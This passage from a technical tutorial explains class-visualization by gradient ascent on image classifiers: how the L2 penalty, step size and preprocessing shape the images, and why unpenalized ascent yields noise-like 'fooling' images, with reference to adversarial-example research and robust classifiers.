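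The λ values in the table differ by a factor of 100, but they aren't directly comparable because λ multiplies squared pixel values and so depends on their units. The same image has a sum of squares 65,025 times smaller if its pixels run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, so a λ of 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale corresponds to about 0.00000003 on the 0-to-255 scale. The effect of λ also depends on how the code applies the penalty. *Class Visualization* uses a function that halves the sum of squares, so its 0.001 is equivalent to 0.0005 in the 2013 formula. *Appendix* states the penalty as 0.1||x||², but its optimizer, AdamW, applies the setting outside the gradient and shrinks every pixel by 5 × 0.1, or half, at each step.

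**Step size.** If the steps are too short, the run ends with the image still close to its starting point and the score still climbing. If they are too long, the score jumps up and down and many pixels reach extreme values. The effect of a given step size also depends on the optimizer. Plain gradient ascent multiplies the gradient by the step size, so a steeper score gives a longer step. AdamW rescales the gradient first, so each pixel moves by up to roughly the step size. A step size of 5 can therefore move a pixel by more than the whole range of a photograph in VGG16's input units, about −2.1 to 2.6. The halving at each step keeps the pixels within about ±10, which is still far outside that range.

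**Number of steps.** The simplest way to check whether a run was long enough is to record the score at every step. If the score is still rising at the end, the run was too short. A long run does not guarantee a good image. An earlier edition of torchbearer's *Visualising CNNs* ran 10,000 steps on the network Inception V1 and produced some shapes resembling a lemon or a cup, but they were less clear than those in the 2013 paper. The tutorial attributes this to the simple penalty and objective, which make the method "highly sensitive to hyper-parameter choices" (settings chosen by hand). Torchbearer's defaults changed from 1024 steps with a λ of 0.001 in older source code to 256 steps with a λ of 0.01 in the documentation of a later version.

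By default, the older torchbearer code maximizes exp(S_c), the exponential of the score, although its documentation describes the method as the one from the 2013 paper. The gradient of exp(S_c) is exp(S_c)∇S_c, which points in the same direction as the gradient of the score but grows much larger as the score rises. At a score of 10, it is about 22,000 times as long. A step size that suits the beginning of the run is then far too large later on, and the penalty, which does not grow in the same way, has almost no effect. If the lemon and the cup came from this version of the code, that may partly explain why they were disappointing.

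**Starting image.** Starting from zero avoids the grain that random starting pixels leave in the result if they don't disappear during the run. In *Class Visualization*, the penalty shrinks the image by 2.5% per step, which on its own would leave about 8% of the initial noise after 100 steps. With a penalty ten times weaker, 78% would remain.

Many networks use dropout during training, which switches off units at random. If dropout stays on, the same image gets a different score each time and the gradient becomes erratic. torchbearer turns dropout off by switching the network to evaluation mode before the first step.

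**Input scaling and display.** The image must be scaled in the same way as the network's training images. For the networks in the torchbearer examples, this means taking pixel values between 0 and 1, subtracting a mean for each colour (0.485 for red) and dividing by a standard deviation (0.229 for red). If the image is optimized in these units, zero is the average colour, and the red values have to be multiplied by 0.229 and then increased by 0.485 for display. Skipping this conversion gives the wrong colours. If the image is instead optimized on the scale from 0 to 1 and converted before it enters the network, zero is black, so the penalty favours dark images over grey ones.

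*Appendix* instead displays its result by stretching the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This always produces a visible picture, even when the pixels are far outside the normal range. But it hides the original contrast, and a single extreme pixel can make everything else look grey.

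## What the L2 penalty does to the image

Collecting the terms that contain the current image x turns the penalized step of the 2013 method into

x becomes (1 − 2ηλ)x + η∇S_c(x)

Each step therefore multiplies every pixel by the same factor, usually just below 1, and then adds the usual multiple of the gradient. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the factor is 0.9. Multiplying by 0.9 moves a pixel that differs from the training mean by 100 closer to the mean by 10, and one that differs by 1 closer by 0.1.

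For the linear score S(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient is (3, 1) at every image. Starting from zero, the first three steps lead to (0.3, 0.1), (0.57, 0.19) and (0.81, 0.27). The gradient adds (0.3, 0.1) at each step, while the penalty subtracts more as the image grows. The ascent converges to (3, 1), where the two cancel.

For any linear score with weights w, they cancel where w = 2λx, so the optimum is

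x* = w/(2λ)

With λ = 0.5 this gives the image (3, 1) and a score of 10. With λ = 0.05 it gives (30, 10) and a score of 100. The weaker penalty produces ten times the contrast, but the first pixel is still three times as far from its mean as the second. If the software stretches each image to fill the display range, the two pictures are identical. *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2018) suggests using this result to check a visualization method on a network's first layer, where the correct answer is known.

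The weaker penalty also needs a longer run. At a step size of 0.1, the ascent takes 44 steps to come within 1% of its optimum with λ = 0.5, and 459 steps with λ = 0.05. If both runs stop after ten steps, the images are (1.95, 0.65) and (2.87, 0.96), which differ far less than the two optima do. Stopping early limits contrast much as a stronger penalty would, so the effective penalty on a finished image depends on when the run stopped as well as on λ.

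The product 2ηλ must not be too large either. Above 1, the factor 1 − 2ηλ is negative, so multiplying the image by it reverses the sign of every pixel value at each step. Above 2, the multiplication also makes the image larger, and the run diverges.

### Pixel decay and the fixed norm

Yosinski and colleagues implemented the penalty as an operation on the image, which they call L2 decay. After each gradient step, they multiply the image by 1 − θ:

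x becomes (1 − θ)(x + η∇S_c(x))

Here the newly added gradient shrinks along with the rest of the image. Nguyen and colleagues put the operation before the gradient is added, which matches the penalized step exactly if θ = 2ηλ. For small θ the order hardly matters. In the version of Yosinski and colleagues, the image stops changing where

∇S_c(x) = θx / (η(1 − θ))

This is the condition for an L2 penalty with λ = θ/(2η(1 − θ)). For the same decay θ, halving the step size η therefore doubles the penalty strength λ.

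Yosinski and colleagues published four combinations of settings that gave recognizable images. Two have no L2 decay, one has θ = 0.3, and one has θ = 0.0001. If the gradient stayed constant, a decay of 0.3 would limit the image to about 2.3 times a single gradient step. A decay of 0.0001 would raise that limit to about 10,000 times, and it removes only about 5% of the starting image over 500 steps. Most of the class images in their paper were made with this last combination, so L2 decay probably had little effect on them, and the blurring used with it had more.

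The fixed norm of the 2009 method leads to the same kind of image. On the sphere ||x|| = ρ, suppose the gradient at some image has a component along the surface. Moving a little in that direction then raises the score without changing the norm, so the image is not yet the best one. At the best image, the gradient must point straight outward, in the direction of x itself. This is again the condition ∇S_c(x) = 2λx, with

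λ = ||∇S_c(x)|| / (2ρ)

For the score 3x₁ + x₂, whose gradient has length 3.16, a penalty with λ = 0.5 and a norm constraint with ρ = 3.16 both give the image (3, 1). When λ and ρ match in this way, the penalty and the constraint have the same stationary points, which are the images where a small change does not affect the objective to first order.

The choice between fixing λ and fixing the norm matters when comparing classes. If a second class has weights (6, 2), its image with λ = 0.5 is (6, 2), which has twice the contrast of the first class's. If the norm is fixed at 3.16 instead, the two classes have the same image. When all classes share one λ, a difference in contrast may mean only that one class's score is steeper than another's.

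### Why a maximum exists

Without a penalty, the class score of many deep networks has no maximum, like the linear score. A network of linear layers (including convolutions and average pooling), ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero) and max-pooling is piecewise linear. This means the space of all images divides into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) start from this known fact in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) also relies on it.

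The small network from the first section, S(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), has two such regions. The score is 6x₁ − 3x₂ where 2x₁ exceeds x₂, and 0 everywhere else. As t increases from 0, the score at the image (t, t) is 3t, which grows without limit, while the score at (−t, t) stays at 0.

Hein and colleagues prove that if one keeps increasing the contrast of any image, the image eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the score changes at a constant rate. If this rate is positive, the score has no upper limit. They also show that, under a mild condition on the weights, the probability of some class approaches 1 in almost every direction.

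However, the score can't grow faster than linearly. There are finitely many regions, so one of them has the longest weight vector. If its length is L, the score rises by at most L per unit of distance, and at distance r from the zero image

S_c(x) − λ||x||² ≤ S_c(0) + Lr − λr²

With L = 10 and λ = 0.5, the right-hand side peaks at r = 10 and drops below S_c(0) beyond r = 20. Every image farther than 20 from the zero image therefore has a lower penalized score than the zero image, so the maximum lies within that distance. In general the limit is L/λ, and any positive λ guarantees a maximum. A penalty proportional to ||x|| instead of its square would guarantee one only if its strength exceeded L.

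Normalization layers change this argument. They divide each unit's output by the overall strength of the outputs around it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) note in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* that multiplying the image's pixel values by a factor then has no effect on the network's output, whereas without such layers it multiplies the activations by the same factor. In practice the divisor usually includes a constant, so very faint images still behave differently. With normalization, the score may therefore be limited even without the penalty, and the penalty mainly sets the image's contrast, which the score doesn't determine. AlexNet, the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, has normalization layers, but VGG16 has none. Simonyan and colleagues list only the layers with weights, so it's unclear from their paper whether their classifier has normalization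 layers. Batch normalization, which is common in later networks, works differently. After training, it multiplies and shifts each output by fixed numbers, so the network remains piecewise linear.

Clipping the pixels to a fixed range also guarantees that the score has a maximum, even without a penalty, and Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images with such a range. But clipping can erase the pattern of the weights from the image. If both pixels must lie between −100 and 100, the score 3x₁ + x₂ is highest at (100, 100), where the pixels are equal even though their weights differ.

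Mahendran and Vedaldi set a hard limit on pixel intensity and found that pixels tended to saturate unless they also used a soft penalty. Their soft penalty uses the sixth power of a pixel's intensity, so it hardly affects moderate values but rises steeply near the limit. For a linear score on a grey image, this penalty makes each pixel's value proportional to the fifth root of its weight. Weights in a ratio of 3 to 1 give pixel values in a ratio of 1.25 to 1, whereas the squared penalty keeps the ratio at 3 to 1.

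### How λ changes the pattern in a deep network

In a deep network, the optimum satisfies the same condition as in the linear case, but with the gradient at the optimum in place of the fixed weights:

x* = ∇S_c(x*)/(2λ)

Jiang and colleagues observe that the image is therefore a multiple of the score's gradient there. One can test whether a run has converged by computing the gradient at the finished image and checking whether the two are proportional. The relation also helps in reading the image, because slightly changing a pixel that is close to the training mean would barely affect the score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* describes typical images made with an L2 penalty as mostly grey, with a few edges and colour patterns in important places.

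The equation doesn't give the optimum directly, since the gradient depends on which linear region the image is in. We can see the effect by adding one ReLU to the two-pixel score:

S(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 5 · max(0, x₂ − 4)

The added unit stays off until the second pixel exceeds 4. Below this threshold the weights are (3, 1), and above it they are (3, 6). Gradient ascent from the zero image, with short steps, then gives these results:

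| λ | Image reached from zero | Penalized score there | Other local optimum | Penalized score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 5 | (3, 6) | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | (5, 1.7) | 8.3 | (5, 10) | 17.5 |
| 0.05 | (30, 60) | 205 | none | – |

With λ = 0.5, the image stops well short of the threshold, and the first pixel ends up three times as far from its mean as the second. With λ = 0.05, the image crosses the threshold, the unit switches on, and the second pixel ends up twice as far from its mean as the first. A reader would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two images about which pixel matters more, even though the classifier is the same. The penalty determines how far the image moves from the average photograph, and therefore which linear regions it passes through.

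At λ = 0.3, the ascent from zero stops at the worse of two local optima. A run that started with the second pixel at 5 would reach the better one.

The example depends on the threshold of 4. If the added unit were max(0, x₂), it would switch on at the first step, and the image would be (3, 6)/(2λ) for every λ. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* gives the general property that, in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the image by a positive number t multiplies the score by t. Doubling the contrast then doubles the score and quadruples the penalty, so halving λ doubles the contrast of each optimum. In a piecewise linear network, λ can change the pattern only because the units have biases, which set the contrast at which they switch on or off.

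The L2 penalty shrinks all pixels by the same factor. This lowers the absolute values of extreme pixels, but within one linear region they remain just as extreme relative to the others. Any relative improvement has to come from the image ending up in a different region. This qualifies a common reason for using the penalty, given by Yosinski and colleagues, that L2 decay tends to prevent a few extreme pixels from dominating the image.

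### The penalty as a Gaussian prior

One can also read the penalty as an assumption about which images are likely before the classifier has any influence. The function exp(−λ||x||²) is, up to a constant, a Gaussian (bell-shaped) probability density. Since ||x||² is a sum over pixels, the density is a product with one factor per pixel value:

exp(−λ||x||²) = exp(−λx₁²) · exp(−λx₂²) · exp(−λx₃²) · …

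Each factor has mean 0 and variance 1/(2λ). The standard deviation is 1 when λ = 0.5 and about 3.2 when λ = 0.05. For zero-centred inputs, the most likely image under this prior is the average training image.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) interprets the L2 decay of earlier work as a prior over images. Without a penalty, all images are equally likely under the prior. The interpretation is exact for log P_c but only approximate for the 2013 objective, because S_c leaves out the term −log Σ_k exp(S_k).

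The two views also apply to reconstructing a photograph from a network's output. Vedaldi's tutorial slides, *Understanding models via visualizations and attribution* (2019), list a penalty, a constraint on the set of allowed images, and a probability over images as three ways to include a prior in this reconstruction.

The Gaussian interpretation gives a sense of scale for λ. If the preprocessing divides each colour channel by its standard deviation, pixel values in real photographs have a variance of about 1, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. The λ of 0.002 in torchbearer's example would correspond to a standard deviation of about 16 in these units, which allows far more contrast than photographs have.

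The centre of the Gaussian also affects the picture. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* uses the penalty λ||x − m||², where m is the average image of the class. For a linear score with weights w, the optimum is m + w/(2λ). The average digit would appear in the picture even if all the weights were zero, so a viewer could mistake it for something the classifier had learned. Centring the penalty on the average of all training images avoids adding this information about the class.

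A larger problem is that the prior treats the pixels as independent. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, but the product above has no factor that involves two pixels. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph of a bell pepper turns it into noise without changing ||x||², so the prior gives the photograph and the noise the same probability. Changing λ doesn't help, because it changes both probabilities equally.

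### Smooth and alternating patterns in a row of four pixels

A row of four grey pixels is enough to show the consequence. Consider a smooth pattern, in which all pixels brighten together, and an alternating one, in which every second pixel darkens:

smooth: (1, 1, 1, 1)/2

alternating: (1, −1, 1, −1)/2

Both have norm 1, and they are at right angles to each other. Suppose the classifier's weights contain the smooth pattern with strength 1 and the alternating pattern with strength 3. Adding them gives

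w = (0.5 + 1.5, 0.5 − 1.5, 0.5 + 1.5, 0.5 − 1.5) = (2, −1, 2, −1)

If an image contains an amount s of the smooth pattern and an amount a of the alternating one, its score is s + 3a, and its sum of squares is s² + a². The penalized objective therefore splits into two separate problems, s − λs² and 3a − λa², with the solutions

s = 1/(2λ) and a = 3/(2λ)

| λ | Image | Smooth amount | Alternating amount |
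|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, −1, 2, −1) | 1 | 3 |
| 0.05 | (20, −10, 20, −10) | 10 | 30 |
| 0.005 | (200, −100, 200, −100) | 100 | 300 |

For every λ, the image contains three times as much of the alternating pattern as of the other, so the alternating pattern accounts for 90% of the sum of squares. The same is true after every step of an ascent from zero, because each step shrinks both amounts by the same factor and then adds three times as much of the alternating pattern as of the other.

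A row from a smooth part of a photograph looks very different. If its differences from the average are (20, 22, 21, 23), it contains 43 of the smooth pattern and −2 of the alternating one. Reversing the sign of every second pixel gives (20, −22, 21, −23) and exchanges the two amounts. The sum of squares is 1854 for both rows, so both get the same L2 penalty. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the priors in earlier work may simply have been too weak, but for this row a larger λ would only make the same alternating pattern fainter. Reducing that pattern relative to the smooth one requires a penalty that compares neighbouring pixels.

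## Why optimization without a penalty gives noise-like images

Simonyan and colleagues (2013) published no class images made without the L2 penalty, and they did not report the probabilities the network gave to the images they published. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune supplied both in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They repeated the 2013 procedure with and without a penalty to find out how high a probability a network gives to images that people can't recognize.

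### Unrecognizable images with 99.99% probability

The experiment used a publicly available version of AlexNet with a top-1 error of 42.6%. The ascent started from the average training photograph plus random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level out of 255, which is too faint to see. It quickly raised the probability of the chosen class to 99.99%, where it stopped, but the images for the 20 classes in the paper are mostly unrecognizable. The network gives a median probability of 86.7% to the photographs it classifies correctly, so these images get a higher probability than at least half of those photographs.

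To apply an L2 penalty, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the image by 0.99 at each step. The images became more recognizable, and their average probability was 98.591%. This small drop in probability corresponds to a larger drop in score. If the 999 other classes all have the same score, going from 99.99% to 98.6% reduces the target's lead over them from about 16 to about 11. Different random draws of the faint starting noise led to visibly different images of the same class.

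"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" also reports such images found without the gradient. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly changed random pixels and kept any image that raised the probability of some class. After 20,000 rounds, the median probability over the 1000 classes was only 21.59%, but for 45 classes it had found an image with a probability of at least 99%. People could not recognize the class in these images either. Such images therefore exist regardless of the search method, though the gradient makes them much easier to find.

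In *How convolutional neural networks see the world*, Chollet (2016) ran a similar test on VGG16. His code for visualizing the network's filters starts from a grey image with some noise and divides each gradient by its root-mean-square size, which prevents very small gradients from stalling the ascent. To visualize classes, he maximized an output of the last layer instead of a filter. The image for "sea snake" quickly reached a probability of 99.9% but did not look like a sea snake. The image for "magpie" resembled the bird only in local textures, such as feathers and perhaps a beak.

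Both experiments maximized the class probability P_c, which also rises when the scores of other classes fall, so some of the noise could come from lowering those scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yosinski and colleagues maximized class scores before the softmax and had the same problem. They report that images made by gradient ascent without further constraints tend to contain extreme pixel values, high-frequency patterns, and copies of the same motif with no overall structure.

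### Scores far from any photograph

Training adjusts a classifier's scores only on photographs, and almost all possible images look nothing like a photograph. The classifier learns to divide the space of images into regions, one per class. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that the region for "lion" may therefore be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs of lions. An image in that region, far from the boundary with other classes, can then get a very high probability without resembling a lion.

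*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) illustrates this freedom with images that depend on only two numbers, a and b, where infinitely many straight boundaries separate two classes perfectly. To give a numerical example, suppose that every photograph of a lemon has a = 1 and b = 0, and every photograph of a lime has a = −1 and b = 0. The lemon score

S = a + tb

is then positive for all lemons and negative for all limes, whatever the value of t. If t is 10, the gradient is (1, 10), and gradient ascent adds ten times as much of the pattern b as of the pattern a. The result consists mostly of a pattern that no photograph contains. Training does nothing to prevent this. Since b is zero in every photograph, the loss does not depend on t, and t keeps the random value it had before training.

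If scores far from photographs are this unconstrained, pure noise should often get a confident label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested this by giving 10,000 images of random noise to a network for handwritten digits. They counted an error whenever the network gave any digit a probability above 50%. This happened for 98.35% of the images, with an average probability of 92.8%. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, made the same kind of error on 93.4% of noise images.

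Noise alone does not produce every class. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labeled about half of the noise images it got wrong as frogs, and none as airplanes. A single step along the gradient, starting from noise, was often enough to produce a chosen class. It succeeded every time for frogs and trucks, 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and 75.3% of the time on average. Goodfellow and colleagues caution that this might work less well with more classes.

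We would also expect training on noise-like images to fix the scores for those images but not for others. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, and one gradient step from the noise still fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues added a "fooling image" class of unrecognizable images, produced by an evolutionary algorithm, to the training data and then evolved new images against the retrained network. For digits, the median probability of the new images was still 99.15% in the 15th round. For ImageNet, one round reduced the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. The ImageNet result is less of an exception than it seems, because their algorithm generated images with regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes, which they suspect are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained network had learned to recognize this style, and it even put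 most of the recognizable images from a similar generator into the new class.

However, the scores of images that look nothing like photographs are not entirely arbitrary. If they were, two separately trained networks would rarely agree on such an image. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images on one ImageNet network and showed them to another with the same design but different initial weights. The two networks chose the same class for 64.4% of the images, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on about 20%. The training photographs or the training procedure therefore influence these scores. The lack of constraints also doesn't explain why optimized images look like noise, since a plain blue square is just as far from a photograph of a lion.

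Nguyen and colleagues expected that a model that also estimates how probable an image is might be harder to fool, because it could discount a high class probability for a very improbable image. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one such model, which misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of adversarial examples, digits they had changed to fool it. This kind of training is therefore not enough by itself, although a better model of photographs might still help.

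### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues propose a different cause, the large number of pixels. Take a linear score with n weights, all of size m but with different signs. Changing each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by

εmn

because every pixel contributes εm. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by about εm√n. The aligned change is therefore √n times as effective. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, and the square root of this is 388.

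Suppose each weight is 0.0001 and each pixel changes by one grey level. A random change then typically moves the score by about 0.04, while the aligned change raises it by 15, which is close to the lead of 16 that gives a probability of 99.99% in the calculation above. A viewer would not notice either change in the image.

A network of ReLUs is linear within each of its regions, so the argument applies to it as long as the change stays within a region. The argument also implies that a classifier with no hidden layers can have this problem, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that one did. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens, with an error of 1.6%. When they changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, against the sign of its weight, the error rose to 99%. The pattern of signs looked to them like noise, with no visible relation to threes or sevens.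 A network whose units respond only to images close to a stored pattern made no errors on random noise, as expected if linearity is the cause.

The number of pixels can't be the whole cause, because the scores of ordinary images also grow with n. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) repeats this objection, which comes from Tanay and Griffin. If a photograph differs from the average by 20 grey levels per pixel in the direction of the weights, its score is 20mn. Changing each pixel by one more grey level in that direction adds mn, which is 5% of that score for any number of pixels.

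*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* makes the related objection that adversarial examples exist whenever the boundary between classes lies close to the photographs, even in two dimensions. In the fruit example with t = 10, raising b by slightly more than 0.1 turns a lime into a lemon. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), a review of proposed causes, adds that experiments have found linear classifiers without this weakness.

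Many small changes can add up to a large effect on the score, so a faint pattern can be effective whether or not it looks like noise. If all 150,528 weights were positive, the aligned change would brighten the whole image evenly and raise the score just as much. The pattern looks like noise only if neighbouring weights often differ in sign.

### High-frequency patterns in the gradient

Yosinski and colleagues suggest why the gradient contains so much fine detail. Many first-layer filters in their network detect edges, some broad and smooth, others made up of fine stripes. In photographs, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones, so the filters for coarse patterns respond more strongly. Over the validation photographs, the five lowest-frequency filters had an average output of 90, about 17 times the average of 5.4 for the five highest-frequency filters.

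For a second-layer unit to use both kinds of filter equally, its weight for a fine filter has to be about 17 times its weight for a coarse one. Backpropagation multiplies the derivative by these same weights, so the gradient contains about 17 times as much of the fine pattern as of the coarse one, if the filters themselves have similar weights.

In the row of four pixels from the previous section, the gradient contained three times as much of the alternating pattern as of the smooth one, and the alternating pattern made up 90% of the image's sum of squares. If the gradient contained 17 times as much, the alternating pattern would make up more than 99%. A classifier that relies equally on coarse and fine patterns in photographs could therefore have a class image made almost entirely of fine ones.

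Yosinski and colleagues call this hypothesis tentative. They measured the filters' outputs but report no measurements of the weights, saying only that these "may generally have to be larger". The hypothesis also depends on the average output being a good summary of how much a filter's output varies, which they say was true in their observations. Measuring the weights that lead out of the fine and coarse filters would test the hypothesis directly.

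The way filters move across the image can also add fine patterns. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* describes this effect in networks that generate images. These networks often build an image from a smaller one using deconvolution, which spreads each number over a patch of the larger image. Where the patches overlap unevenly, a checkerboard appears. The backward pass through a convolutional layer performs the same operation, so it can add the same kind of pattern to the gradient.

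For example, suppose a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time along a row of nine pixels. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and 7 to 9. If all its weights are 1 and each of the four results has a derivative of 1, the gradient is

(1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1)

because three of the pixels belong to two patches. This alternation comes only from the step of two pixels. In the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, the first filters were 11 × 11 pixels and moved four pixels at a time, so a pixel away from the border belongs to between four and nine patches, depending on its position. Max-pooling has a similar effect, because only the largest value in each neighbourhood receives a derivative and the others get zero.

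These patterns certainly arise, but it is less clear how much they contribute to the noise. Training could produce filter weights that cancel the uneven overlap. VGG16 does have max-pooling, but its convolutional filters move one pixel at a time and so don't overlap unevenly, and Chollet's images from VGG16 still did not resemble their classes. The evolutionary algorithm used no gradient and still found unrecognizable images to which the network assigned a probability of 99%, so the network's high scores for such images are not just a side effect of backpropagation.

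### Predictive patterns that people do not see

According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), photographs contain patterns that help predict the class but that people do not notice. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns. This view differs from the explanations so far, which treat the noise as a flaw in the classifier.

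A small change to the fruit example shows this. Suppose lemons have b = 0.1 and limes have b = −0.1, while a varies widely because some lemons are greenish and some limes are yellowish. The faint pattern b is then the more reliable clue, so training gives it a large weight t, and the gradient again points mostly toward b. Because t is now learned rather than left over from before training, a second network trained on the same photographs would also learn a large t. This account fits the agreement that Nguyen and colleagues observed between separately trained networks, but so does the explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues, who suppose that different networks learn similar weights when they learn the same task.

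A more direct test is to train a new classifier on the patterns themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* uses adversarial examples as training images, each labelled with the class that the original classifier wrongly assigned. For example, a changed photograph that still looks like a dog to a person would be labelled "cat". If the changes contained nothing typical of real cats, the new classifier should learn nothing useful about cats from them. Instead, the changes carried information that generalizes to the target class. The paper presents this as evidence against the "boundary tilting" account in Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). In that account, adversarial examples result from overfitting, and the boundary between classes tilts so that it lies close to the photographs, as it does in the first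 version of the fruit example with t = 10.

Adversarial examples are slightly changed photographs, whereas a class image starts from a blank or random image and changes it much more, so the two don't necessarily contain the same patterns. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* provides a closer link by reporting that one can even train a classifier on random noise adjusted until another classifier confidently assigns it to a class. These images are very similar to class images made without a penalty.

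### Gradient ascent on robust classifiers

One can test these explanations by changing how the classifier is trained while keeping its design and the ascent the same. A robust classifier is trained to give the right answer even when someone changes the image slightly in the worst possible way. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss L(x, y) over photographs x with labels y. Adversarial training, the usual way of making a classifier robust, instead minimizes the average of

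max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ||δ|| ≤ ε

At each training step, the software runs a short gradient ascent on the image to find a harmful change δ, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared robust and ordinary ResNet-50 networks in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. To train the robust ImageNet network, they altered the training images in seven steps of size 0.5 within a radius of ε = 3, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of size 3, spread evenly over the image, is about two grey levels per pixel value. The ordinary network correctly classified 76.13% of unaltered photographs but only 0.13% of photographs with a worst-case change of this size. The robust network correctly classified 57.90% and 35.16%, respectively.

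They then maximized single units in the second-to-last layer, without any image penalty or blurring. The ascent started from random photographs or from noise and took 200 steps of size 1, so the nominal limit of 1000 on the total change never applied. With the ordinary network, the activation rose easily, but the images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. With the robust network, recognizable features appeared, and the same unit gave the same feature from different starting images. The feature was also visible in the photographs that activated the unit most strongly. The robust network's images were more recognizable even than those from an ordinary VGG16 whose ascent was constrained by randomly shifting and rotating the image, although the robust network's ascent had no such constraint.

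The class scores are weighted sums of these units. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues generated images of whole classes in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They describe this as maximizing the class score, but their formula minimizes the classification loss, which is equivalent to maximizing log P_c. The resulting 224 × 224 images are diverse and often realistic, even though the classifier got only 45% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right.

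| | Engstrom and colleagues | Santurkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maximized quantity | one unit in the second-to-last layer | log P_c |
| Starting image | photographs or noise | random image with the coarse colours and layout of the class |
| Steps | 200 of size 1 | 60 of size 1 |
| Limit on the total change | 1000 | 40 |

Santurkar and colleagues used some information about what each class looks like. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to all training photographs of a class, reduced to a quarter of their resolution, and drew the starting images from it. A starting image for "ladybug" may therefore already have a blurred reddish area in the right place. The limit of 40 also keeps the result near the starting image, within about 26 grey levels per pixel value on average.

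In another experiment, they started from photographs of one class and maximized the score of a different class, with 500 steps and a limit of 300. These images also came to resemble the target class, so the classifier must have supplied the features missing from the original photographs.

Santurkar and colleagues also measured the quality of their generated images. The Inception Score, which is high when another classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary, was 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, one of the best image generators at the time. But BigGAN did much better on a measure of how closely the images match real photographs, scoring 7.4 against 36.0, where lower is better. They attribute the difference to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too. The high Inception Score is therefore weaker evidence of realism than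 a viewer's judgement.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) also states that raising the probability of a class produces meaningful features of that class with a robust classifier, but imperceptible and meaningless changes with an ordinary one. An early sign of the effect appeared in the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a network's weights became "significantly more localized and interpretable" after adversarial training on digits.

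### What the robust classifiers show about the cause

The ordinary and the robust ResNet-50 have the same filter sizes, strides, pooling and number of input pixels. If these were enough to produce the noise, both networks would produce it. Uneven overlap and pooling may still contribute to the noise in ordinary networks, but only in combination with the weights that ordinary training produces. Adversarial training reduces the effect that many small aligned changes have on the score, which fits the mechanism that Goodfellow and colleagues describe.

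It is more surprising that a constraint applied only near the photographs still has an effect far from them. Training covered changes of up to size 3, while the ascent could move 200 away. Engstrom and colleagues note that robust training affects the network's behaviour globally even though ε is quite small.

The first version of the fruit example shows how this can happen. For the lemon at (1, 0) with t = 10, the worst change of size 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 × √(1 + 10²) = 1.005, from 1 to −0.005, so the classifier labels the lemon a lime. With t = 0, the score would drop only to 0.9. Adversarial training therefore reduces t, which changes the gradient for every image because they all share the same weight. A deep network has different gradients in different regions, but these regions also share weights.

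In the second version of the example, where b is a faint but reliable clue, adversarial training also reduces t if it covers changes of size 0.2. A change of this size can give a lemon the b of a lime, so b no longer helps. Ignoring b makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary photographs in this version, but not in the first, where b is zero in all photographs. The robust ResNet-50 was 18 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one, which suggests that at least some of what it learned to ignore was useful. The drop could also have other causes, such as adversarial training being a harder task for a network of the same size.

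The evidence is good that training constrains scores poorly on images unlike photographs and that small aligned changes can add up to a large effect. Direct evidence also shows that noise-like patterns can be predictive, but it comes from adversarial examples and adjusted noise rather than from class images. The role of the filter statistics remains a conjecture. Adversarial training might work partly by shrinking large weights on fine patterns, but neither 2019 paper on robust classifiers reports measuring this.

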